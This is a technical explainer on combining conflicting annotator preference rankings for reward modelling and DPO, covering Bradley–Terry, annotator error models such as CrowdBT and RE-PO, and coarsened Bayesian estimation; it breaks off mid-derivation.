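# Combining conflicting human preference rankings without a model of annotator error

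## What goes wrong when annotators' preferences conflict?

Rank aggregation combines many people's rankings of the same items into a single ranking. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda wrote about it in 1781 in the context of elections, and engineers have since faced it in search results, peer grading and image rating. Developers of AI assistants now face it too. They ask annotators which of two responses to a prompt is better, then use the answers to fit a reward model, a function that scores each response. Later training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts the assistant so that its responses score higher.

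*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, collected judgements from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. In any pool this large and varied, some annotators are careless, some lack the expertise, and some simply want a different kind of answer. Their labels contradict one another, and the standard training procedure has to handle the contradictions somehow.

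### From one judgement to a score

The AI company Anthropic described its procedure for collecting preference data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A crowdworker types a message, sees two candidate responses, picks the more helpful and honest one, and marks how strong the preference is. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Each remaining comparison enters training as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

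The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, links these numbers to choices. It sets the chance that an annotator prefers A to B to

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The predicted chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is ahead by 1, and 88% when A is ahead by 2. Training minimises the log loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs. If the model puts A ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13 for a label preferring A and 2.13 for a label preferring B. The gradient with respect to the gap is also about seven times as large for the B label, so a few dissenting labels can change the scores considerably.

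Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, set out the usual starting point: RLHF looks for a policy $\pi$ (the language model being trained) with a high average reward, minus a penalty $\beta$ times its divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that objective makes $\pi(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the DPO loss:

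$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

It is the same log loss with a different expression for the score, so it treats conflicting labels in the same way.

Some developers collect rankings instead of single comparisons. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of $k$ responses contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step and averaging their loss.

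The Plackett–Luce model avoids the split. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, each with chances proportional to the weights $e^{r}$ of the responses still left:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{l=j}^{k} e^{r(x,y_l)}}.$$

With two responses, the Plackett–Luce model is the same as Bradley–Terry. With three responses A, B and C, weighted 3, 2 and 1, the probability of the order A, B, C is $3/6 \times 2/3 = 1/3$. Multiplying the three pair probabilities gives $3/5 \times 3/4 \times 2/3 = 0.3$ instead, because treating the pairs as independent leaves some probability for circular outcomes, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

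### Three claims inside the homogeneity assumption

Both models usually assume that all annotators are equally accurate and agree on one underlying ranking, which Pan, Tsang and colleagues (2019) call the homogeneity assumption in *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification*. The likelihood also multiplies one factor per label, which is correct only if annotators' errors are independent. Any of these three assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

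The assumption that annotators are equally accurate is the easiest to doubt. At one stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers had decided which workers to keep based on the quality of their dialogues rather than by checking their labels. An inaccurate annotator among those 20 would have labeled thousands of pairs.

Whether annotators share a target ranking depends on the question. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, contrast "which smartphone company is the biggest?", which has an answer, with "which company is best for making phones?", where a Samsung enthusiast and someone who wants a balanced reply will rank the same responses differently without either making a mistake. Such cases are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging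 Preferences*, sorted disagreements from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, by cause. Response length played a part in 38% and 44% of them respectively, and errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive, in 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes. Three of the researchers judged the causes on small samples, and they agreed only moderately.

Annotators' judgements are not independent when they share a habit. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The likelihood counts a hundred annotators with that habit as a hundred separate pieces of evidence, though together they provide no more than one would. Position on the screen may have a similar effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first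 in 36.5%, but notes that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

### Seventy votes against thirty

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 70 choose A. Write $d$ for the score gap. The average log loss is

$$L(d) = -0.7 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.3 \ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),$$

and its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.7$. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, that is, at $d = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work with the general case, in which every annotator may have different tastes. The loss depends on the annotators only through the pooled win probability, their average chance of choosing A, and a perfect fit makes the gap equal to its log-odds.

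The gap is 0.85 whether all 100 people each pick A seven times in ten, 70 always pick A and 30 always pick B, or 40 reliable judges pick A and the other 60 choose at random. Collecting more votes from the same population makes the estimate more precise but doesn't help distinguish these cases.

In DPO, the effect of the same 70–30 split depends on $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the odds of A over B are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800, times what they were in the reference model. A model that started out indifferent between the two would then almost never choose B over A.

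Many developers take a majority vote before training, which turns a 70–30 split into 100–0. The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, and only the limits of the model or the training run stop the gap from growing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared training on majority labels with training on every label separately, using MultiPref. Where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, a Bradley–Terry model gave that response a 79% chance of winning on average when trained on majority labels, and 67% when trained on every label.

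They also argue that reward models score disputed pairs much like agreed ones. Their regression model, trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, only partly supports this. Its mean score gap was 1.57 on agreed preferences, 0.86 on agreed ties and 1.22 on disputed pairs, almost exactly midway between the two. The gap rose to 1.34 where annotators had strong preferences in both directions, whereas a model that detected conflict should have a smaller gap on those pairs.

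Conflict also interferes with what a model learns across prompts. When Zhang, Jing and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the training labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. In theory, random flips should be fairly harmless, since reversing 40% of the labels on a unanimous pair leaves a 60–40 majority and a gap of 0.41 with the right sign. But most prompts have only a few labels, so the majority cannot correct the flips pair by pair. Opposed tastes may do a different kind of harm. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to rely on surface cues such as text format, though the paper gives no figures for this.

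Bradley–Terry can exactly fit any split between two responses that isn't unanimous, but it can fail with three. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues use these proportions to show that no scores fit. Each of the three preferences would need a score gap of $\ln 2$, for a total of about 2.08, but the gaps around the cycle must sum to zero for any fixed scores. If all pairs count equally, the best fit gives the three responses equal scores and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. This is misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the distribution behind the data.

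### How often annotators agree

Published agreement figures are hard to compare because researchers measure agreement in different ways. The simplest measure is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefers response A, two annotators picked at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A 70–30 split on every comparison therefore gives only 58% agreement, and an 84–16 split gives 73%.

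NVIDIA's researchers use quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa on a scale that includes the strength of the preference. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between two annotators' scores to the mean squared difference expected if their scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0, so a kappa of 0.49 does not mean 49% agreement. Two other percentages come from *TaP* (2025), a project on automated preference data, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which includes a test of whether people agree with themselves.

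| Data and year | What was compared | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful–harmless, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers, about 320 pairs | about 63% | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training labellers with each other; separate held-out labellers | 72.6 ± 1.5%; 77.3 ± 1.3% | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
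| MultiPref, 2024 | Four annotators per pair | kappa 0.268 | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Differences between helpfulness ratings, all annotations kept | kappa 0.389 | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Direct comparisons, 3–5 annotators, before and after filtering | kappa 0.489; 0.878 | Wang, Bukharin and colleagues |
| TaP, 2025 | Human annotators with each other, 300 samples | near 80% | *TaP* |
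| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Direct comparisons after filtering | kappa 0.890 | Wang, Zeng and colleagues |
| Memory-use comparisons, 2026 | The same 10 people three days apart, 75 comparisons | 68.0% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |

Zhang, Jing and colleagues write that Anthropic and NVIDIA report annotator consistency of 60–70%. The claim about Anthropic has some basis in a figure of 63%, but that figure measures how often researchers agreed with crowdworkers, not how often annotators agreed with each other, and the researchers suspected that the sample was a poor one. For NVIDIA, Zhang, Jing and colleagues cite the HelpSteer2 dataset. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report the agreement on its helpfulness ratings as a kappa of 0.791, which does not translate into a percentage, so the range remains unconfirmed for NVIDIA.

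The kappas are high in large part because the data were filtered. HelpSteer2-Preference kept the three most similar annotations of each task and dropped the 10% of tasks where those three still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Removing the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference used the same first steps. This filtering removes sincere minority views as well as careless labels. In the unfiltered data, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators chose opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so.

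The repeat test puts a rough limit on these numbers. People who had called a response "much better" preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% for "slightly better". With 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. Still, if people contradict themselves in about three cases out of ten, some of the disagreement between annotators does not come from lasting differences in taste.

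### Distances between votes, models and rankings

The methods in the following sections need a measure of how far observed data lie from what a model predicts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

If votes split 70–30 and a model predicts 50–50, the KL divergence is $0.7 \ln 1.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.6 = 0.082$. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.087, so the order matters. The KL divergence is the part of the log loss that training can remove. With a 70–30 split, the loss cannot fall below 0.611, and a model that predicts 50–50 has a loss 0.082 higher. If a model assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurred, the divergence is infinite.

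Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$. With two outcomes, it is the difference in the share for A, here 0.2, so turning a 70–30 split of 100 votes into 50–50 means changing 20 votes. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is always at least twice the square of the total variation distance (0.082 against 0.080 in this example).

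Kendall's tau distance counts the item pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Dividing this count by the total number of pairs gives the ranking error, which runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed ones. With two items, the error can only be 0 or 1, so the 100 votes have an average error of 0.3 relative to the ranking "A above B". With three items, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B disagree on one of the three pairs, so the error is 0.33.

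These distances make it possible to be robust without specifying how annotators err. An explicit error model adds a mechanism, such as each annotator flipping labels at their own rate. Pan and colleagues object that the enlarged model is as likely as the old one to be wrong about any mechanism it leaves out. They instead assume only that data fitting the ranking model lie within a stated distance of the data collected, and they estimate over that whole neighbourhood. This assumption limits the total error without specifying who caused it or which options it favoured. For the 70–30 pair, a total variation radius of 0.1 allows any share for A between 60% and 80%, and so any score gap between 0.41 and 1.39, which keeps A ahead. At a radius above 0.2, the neighbourhood includes majorities for B, so the votes alone no longer determine which option ranks higher.

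## What do explicit models of annotator error assume?

An annotator error model describes how often and in what way each annotator's answers depart from the truth. Researchers estimate the annotators' reliabilities and the ranking together, so that someone who is often wrong on clear comparisons has less influence on disputed ones. These models allow annotators to differ in accuracy, but they assume that one true ranking exists, and most also assume that annotators err independently.

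### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. Their model gives each annotator $k$ a table of error rates $\pi_k(o \mid c)$, the chance of answering $o$ when the truth is $c$. If annotators err independently and answer $c$ is correct in a share $\mu_c$ of all cases, then

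$$P(\text{truth} = c \mid \text{answers}) \propto \mu_c \prod_k \pi_k(y_k \mid c),$$

where $y_k$ is annotator $k$'s answer. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm computes these probabilities from the current error rates, then recomputes the error rates by treating the probabilities as fractional counts of true answers. It repeats the two steps until the likelihood stops rising.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better, and three annotators with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% compare them. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. These answers have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. A is therefore better with probability 0.8, although it lost the vote 2–1.

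A full table can describe specific habits. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses one for people who grade AI responses as incorrect, partly correct or correct. The table can describe a strict grader who often marks good answers down but rarely marks bad ones up. For pairwise choices, a table could describe an annotator who favours the second response on the screen and is right 95% of the time when that response is better, but only 75% of the time when the first is better.

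### CrowdBT and PeerGrader

Dawid and Skene's model treats every comparison as a separate question, so labels on A against B and B against C do not help it compare A with C. CrowdBT, from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, connects the comparisons through Bradley–Terry scores. Annotator $k$ reports the true preference with probability $\eta_k$ and its reverse otherwise. With $d$ as the score gap between A and B,

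$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(d) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-d).$$

At $\eta_k = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. At 0.5, the probability is one half whatever the scores are, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the scores. Below 0.5, a label preferring one item counts as evidence for the other.

If A and B have equal scores and an annotator with $\eta = 0.2$ prefers A, the probability that A is truly better drops from 0.5 to 0.2, just as it would if an annotator with $\eta = 0.8$ preferred B. If all 100 annotators in the earlier 70–30 split had $\eta = 0.2$, the best fit would solve $0.2p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.7$, where $p = \sigma(d)$. This gives $p = 1/6$ and puts B ahead by $\ln 5 = 1.61$. If they all had $\eta = 0.8$, A would be ahead by 1.61, and with $\eta = 1$ it would be ahead by 0.85. All three solutions fit the 70–30 split perfectly, so any evidence about $\eta$ has to come from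 the same annotators' answers on other pairs.

Raman and Joachims (2014), in *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, give each student grader a positive scale factor instead. In the Bradley–Terry version of their method, which later work calls PeerGrader, the chance of preferring A is $\sigma(\eta_k d)$. A grader with a scale factor of 0.5 picks the better of two essays 62% of the time when the gap is 1, and 99% of the time when it is 10. A CrowdBT annotator with $\eta = 0.8$ is right 64% of the time at a gap of 1, but never more than 80% of the time, however large the gap. The scale factor therefore suits people who miss fine distinctions, while CrowdBT suits people who sometimes click without looking. Because the scale factor is positive, PeerGrader can shrink a grader's influence almost to nothing but cannot reverse it.

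Chen and colleagues tested CrowdBT on 491 documents with known reading levels, using 12,728 comparisons from 624 annotators, who could each make at most 40. At the regularisation strength that worked best for most of the methods, CrowdBT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.6% for a model with a variance term for each annotator (similar to PeerGrader's scale factor), 68.2% for Bradley–Terry, and 66.9% for Bradley–Terry fitted to majority votes. The gains are small, but about half the annotators had an estimated $\eta$ near 1, so there was little unreliability to correct. The researchers also used the reliability estimates to choose each pair and annotator for the expected gain in information. They reached 90% of the best accuracy after 450 labels this way, compared with 2,150 when they chose at random.

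Raman and Joachims wanted to identify careless graders as well as rank the work. They added ten simulated "lazy" graders, who graded at random, to data from a class of about 170 students. The best variants of their method placed all ten among the 20 least reliable graders of posters, but only 70–80% of them when the students graded written reports. Each student had graded about seven posters but only four reports, so the method had more evidence about each grader from the posters. Each poster also had about 24 reviews, compared with about 13 for each report, so the estimated ranking used to judge graders was probably better too.

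### Versions for language models

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the CrowdBT formula with a language model supplying the preference probabilities. Let $p$ be the model's current probability for the preference that an annotator recorded. The chance that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

Training then counts the label as two weighted votes, with weight $w$ for the recorded choice and $1-w$ for the opposite choice. The annotator's new reliability is the average $w$ over their labels, which the researchers approximate with a running average over training batches.

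RE-PO reduces the influence of labels that contradict the model, especially when the score gap is large. In ordinary training, a label that contradicts a score gap of 2 pulls on the gap with a force of 0.88, and one that contradicts a gap of 5 pulls with a force of 0.99. In RE-PO the force is $w - p$. With $\eta_k = 0.9$, that is 0.43 for the gap of 2 and 0.05 for the gap of 5. This helps if the model is right about the comparison, but a model that is confidently wrong will discount the labels that would correct it. Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers each annotator's true reliability, but only for a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that it might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned.

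The main tests used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges responses against reference outputs. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate of DPO from 28.5% to 35.5% on Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% on Llama-3-8B. It also improved on the standard version of three other training losses on both models. However, label smoothing, which replaces every label with a slightly less certain one, had a higher length-controlled win rate than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of loss and model. The seven-point gain on Mistral came with a starting reliability of 0.9. Starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%, roughly two and a half to three points above DPO.

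Those runs cannot show whether telling annotators apart is useful, because the data had no annotator identities and the researchers treated every label as coming from one person. MultiPref identifies the 227 annotators in its training split. With a separate reliability for each annotator, the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama. The baseline was plain DPO, so part of the gain may come from softening labels in general.

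*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, which also estimates annotator reliability and infers a true label for each pair. It then adjusts the training objective so that pairs with high consensus count for more. The abstract claims better results than widely used RLHF methods but gives no figures. Weighting by consensus also assumes that a divided vote is a poor guide to what the model should learn.

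*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) combines PeerGrader's formula with CrowdBT's ability to reverse labels. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives expert $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ that can be negative, and models the probability that the expert prefers A as $\sigma(\alpha_k d)$. For a fixed reward, the gradient raises $\alpha_k$ when the expert's labels agree with the reward, moves it towards zero when they are unrelated, and makes it negative when they are consistently opposed. The researchers tested the method on simulated robot control, not language models. With three reliable experts and one who reversed the true reward, they report that the method learned strong policies where training with equal weights collapsed. However, the simulated experts followed the same formula as the model, and the robust methods used for comparison were not designed for an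 expert whose labels are consistently reversed.

### Too few labels to judge an annotator

Pan and colleagues object that in many applications each user supplies only one preference, so a reliability parameter for each user overfits. In CrowdBT, for example, the likelihood of a single label is linear in $\eta_k$, so it is highest at 0 or 1. The best estimate is $\eta_k = 1$ if the current scores agree with the label, and $\eta_k = 0$ if they disagree even slightly. When $\eta_k = 0$, the model reverses the label and treats it as further evidence for the scores it contradicted.

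A few labels give only a rough estimate of an annotator's accuracy. If an annotator is right 80% of the time, checking 20 of their labels against an answer key gives an estimate with a standard error of 9 percentage points. With 200 labels, the standard error is about 3 points. Without an answer key, the uncertainty is larger because the correct ranking must also be estimated.

The usual remedy is to pool information across annotators through a prior on reliability. In some of their simulations, Chen and colleagues used a Beta(10, 1) prior, which has a mean of 0.91. With this prior, an annotator whose only answer is known to be wrong gets an estimated reliability of 0.83 instead of zero. Raman and Joachims used a Gamma prior on the scale factor, and Bonagiri and colleagues put priors on every row of the error table. A hierarchical model estimates the prior itself from the whole crowd. Pooling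 prevents absurd estimates, but when everyone has given only two or three labels, the estimated reliabilities all stay close to the average, and the resulting ranking is nearly the one that equal reliabilities would give.

### Errors that depend on the prompt

CrowdBT assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every comparison. But an annotator might judge casual conversation correctly 90% of the time and only be able to guess about computer code. If they label an even mix of the two, CrowdBT will estimate their reliability $\eta$ at about 0.7, which gives too little weight to their labels on conversation and too much to their labels on code.

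Shared errors are a more serious problem because Dawid and Skene's formula assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose three annotators, each with an estimated accuracy of 80%, all prefer the worse of two responses because it includes a link they don't know is broken. Starting from even odds, the formula multiplies their error rates and gives that response a 98% chance of being the better one. If a fourth annotator checks the link and disagrees, that annotator's estimated reliability falls.

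Some models let reliability vary with the material. PeerGrader does this to a limited extent, since its graders err more on close pairs. Hosseini and colleagues describe two other approaches. One, by Czempin and others, learns how an annotator's expertise changes with context. Its main setting excludes adversarial annotators and relies on a trusted validation set to choose the final model. The other, Deep Crowd-BT, estimates a reliability for each comparison from the annotator's identity, other people's labels on the same comparison and the current reward. It needs several labels per comparison. Both approaches also estimate more from the same data, which makes the shortage of labels more serious, and neither can detect an error that everyone makes unless some labels come from a trusted source.

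These extensions are still open to an objection from Pan and colleagues, who argue that an enlarged model can be wrong about whatever it leaves out, and that a model flexible enough to cover every possible disturbance would be intractable. The objection is fair, but a model that misspecifies annotator error can still be closer to the truth than one that ignores it. CrowdBT's results on reading levels are a modest example.

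### Reversing every score and every reliability

In CrowdBT, negating every score and replacing every $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$ swaps the two terms of the formula without changing their sum, so the reversed ranking fits the data exactly as well as the original. In TriTrust-PBRL, changing the sign of the reward and every trust value leaves each product $\alpha_k d$ unchanged. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) had already allowed signed reliabilities and, according to Hosseini and colleagues, recognised the same ambiguity. More data cannot resolve this ambiguity. A language model trained on the wrong solution would learn to produce the responses that reliable annotators liked least.

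Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine the rewards and trust values, except for this reversal and a harmless change of scale and offset. The theorem requires that comparisons link all the items and that experts label some of the same pairs. In their own experiments, each expert labelled separate pairs, so the proof does not apply, and only the shared reward function connects the experts' labels.

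The standard approach is to assume that most annotators beat chance and to start the fitting from that assumption. Chen and colleagues start with $\eta_k = 1$ for every annotator, so the first set of scores follows the majority. Using 100 simulated annotators who gave 4,000 labels on 400 pairs, they compared this with a start based on each annotator's accuracy on five "gold" pairs with known answers. The table gives the share of pairs in the correct order.

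| Average annotator accuracy | Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT, everyone starts at 1 | CrowdBT, start from five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

When annotators' average accuracy is one third, CrowdBT with the majority start produces a more thoroughly reversed ranking than Bradley–Terry does. Five gold pairs per annotator are enough to correct it. CrowdBT's good result with the majority start at an average accuracy of 0.5 was probably partly luck, because the simulated crowd was symmetric around chance and another random draw could have tipped the starting scores toward the reversed ranking.

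TriTrust-PBRL also depends heavily on its starting values. It begins with equal trust in every expert and the last layer of the reward network set to zero, so the first update is close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry step in which the larger side wins. In simulations with three reliable experts and one adversary, this zero start found the correct direction in all 200 runs. A large random starting reward led to the correct direction in only 36% of runs, because the trust values adapted to an arbitrary ranking before the labels had corrected it. With one reliable expert and three adversaries, the zero start chose the wrong direction every time. Across all 66 mixtures of ten experts, it succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered adversaries.

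PeerGrader and RE-PO fix the direction in other ways. PeerGrader allows only positive scale factors, so it can't use the information in a consistently backwards grader's rankings. RE-PO starts from a language model that already has reasonable preferences. The majority assumption is usually plausible for preference data if the question has a right answer. When annotators differ in taste, though, a low $\eta_k$ may belong to someone who sincerely wants the opposite of what most people want, and the model will treat that person's votes as evidence for the options they rejected.

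### When an annotator model is the better choice

These models work best when the data record who gave each label, each person has labelled hundreds of comparisons, and people's errors are fairly stable from one prompt to the next. A company that gets most of its labels from a few long-serving annotators, as Anthropic did at one stage, is in this position and can estimate each annotator's accuracy closely if they have labelled some of the same comparisons. Giving each annotator a few comparisons with known answers would also show whether that annotator is right more often than wrong.

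An annotator model also helps estimate who needs retraining, who should be paid for careful work, and whom to ask next, which a more robust ranking does not. Little can be estimated if annotator identities are missing or most people have contributed only a few labels. Pan and colleagues claim that their method, which needs no annotator identities, has its greatest advantage when each user has supplied too few annotations.

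## How does estimating over a neighbourhood of the data work?

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives the plausibility of each setting of a model's parameters. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that those parameters would produce the observed data, and rescales the product to sum to one. The result is the posterior. This method conditions on the exact data, as if the model had generated every label. As more labels arrive, the posterior narrows around a single setting, even if some labels came from careless or dissenting annotators and no setting fits the data.

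Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, proposed conditioning on the event that data drawn from the model lie near the observed data, rather than match them exactly. Pan and colleagues applied this idea, called coarsening, to rankings. Their method, CoarsenRank, adds one number to an ordinary ranking model.

### A tied vote with recording errors

Miller and Dunson introduce the idea with repeated trials that have two outcomes, which could equally be votes between responses A and B. They ask whether the chance of a vote for A is exactly one half. Half the prior probability goes to that hypothesis, and the other half is spread evenly over all other values. After $n$ votes with a share $\bar{x}$ for A, the posterior probability of a tie is

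$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{n}\,B\big(1+n\bar{x},\; 1+n(1-\bar{x})\big)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Suppose the true chance is one half but recording errors raise A's share to 51%. After 100,000 votes, the formula gives a tie a probability of about one in two million. The difference from 50% is real, but it comes entirely from the recording errors.

The coarsened version replaces $n$ with $1/(1/n + 1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ reflects how large an error seems plausible. Near an even split, shifting the share by $\delta$ produces a KL divergence of about $2\delta^2$. Miller and Dunson set the expected divergence, $1/\alpha$, to this value. A tolerance of two percentage points gives $\alpha = 1{,}250$. The 100,000 votes then count as 1,235, and the probability of a tie is 96%. If A's share were 56%, well outside the tolerance, that probability would be 0.4%.

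Collecting more votes would barely change either result. Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate, since some uncertainty about the true distribution remains however much corrupted data one collects. The main drawback they identify is that the coarsened posterior is wider than necessary if the data turn out cleaner than expected. They also write that modelling the corruption is the most sensible approach when it is easy to do.

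### From a neighbourhood to a tempered likelihood

CoarsenRank assumes that behind the $N$ observed rankings lie $N$ ideal ones, drawn from a model that satisfies the homogeneity assumption. Let $F$ be the distribution of the observed rankings, that is, the share of the data that each possible ranking makes up, and let $F^*$ be the same for the ideal rankings. The assumption is that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F \,\|\, F^*) < \varepsilon.$$

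Nobody knows the right radius $\varepsilon$, so Pan and colleagues give it an exponential prior with rate $\alpha$. The expected radius is then $1/\alpha$, and the chance that the radius exceeds some distance $d$ is $e^{-\alpha d}$. An ideal dataset at distance $d$ from the observed one therefore gets weight $e^{-\alpha d}$, so its influence fades gradually with distance instead of stopping at a fixed boundary. Averaging over all the ideal datasets that a model with parameters $\theta$ might produce gives the posterior

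$$P(\theta \mid \text{near the data}) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F \| F^*)}\Big],$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior on the parameters. Coarsening averages over the neighbourhood in this way, whereas worst-case reweighting trains on the one distribution in it that makes the loss largest.

The average has a simple approximation, which is easiest to see with two outcomes. Let $p$ be the observed share for A, $q$ the model's probability of A, and $s$ the share for A in an ideal sample of size $N$. The share $s$ is roughly normal around $q$ with variance $v/N$, where $v = q(1-q)$. For $s$ near $p$, the KL divergence is roughly $(p-s)^2/2v$, so the weight $e^{-\alpha D}$ is a normal curve with variance $v/\alpha$. Averaging one normal curve over another adds their variances, which gives

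$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha D}\big] \;\approx\; \text{constant} \times \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}{1/N + 1/\alpha}\right).$$

The term $1/N$ comes from sampling error and the term $1/\alpha$ from corruption. Miller and Dunson's general result has the same form for any finite number of outcomes, provided the model is close to the data.

The last step uses the link between KL divergence and likelihood. For $N$ rankings $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_N$, the quantity $N D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F \| P_\theta)$ equals $-\sum_n \ln P_\theta(\rho_n)$ plus a term that does not depend on $\theta$. The posterior becomes

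$$P(\theta \mid \text{near the data}) \;\approx\; \text{constant} \times \pi(\theta) \prod_{n=1}^{N} P_\theta(\rho_n)^{\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + N}.$$

This is a tempered likelihood, the ordinary likelihood raised to a power between 0 and 1. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 100$, the power is $100/1{,}100 = 0.091$, so the 1,000 rankings count as about 91. In general they count as

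$$N\tau = \frac{N\alpha}{N+\alpha} = \frac{1}{1/N + 1/\alpha},$$

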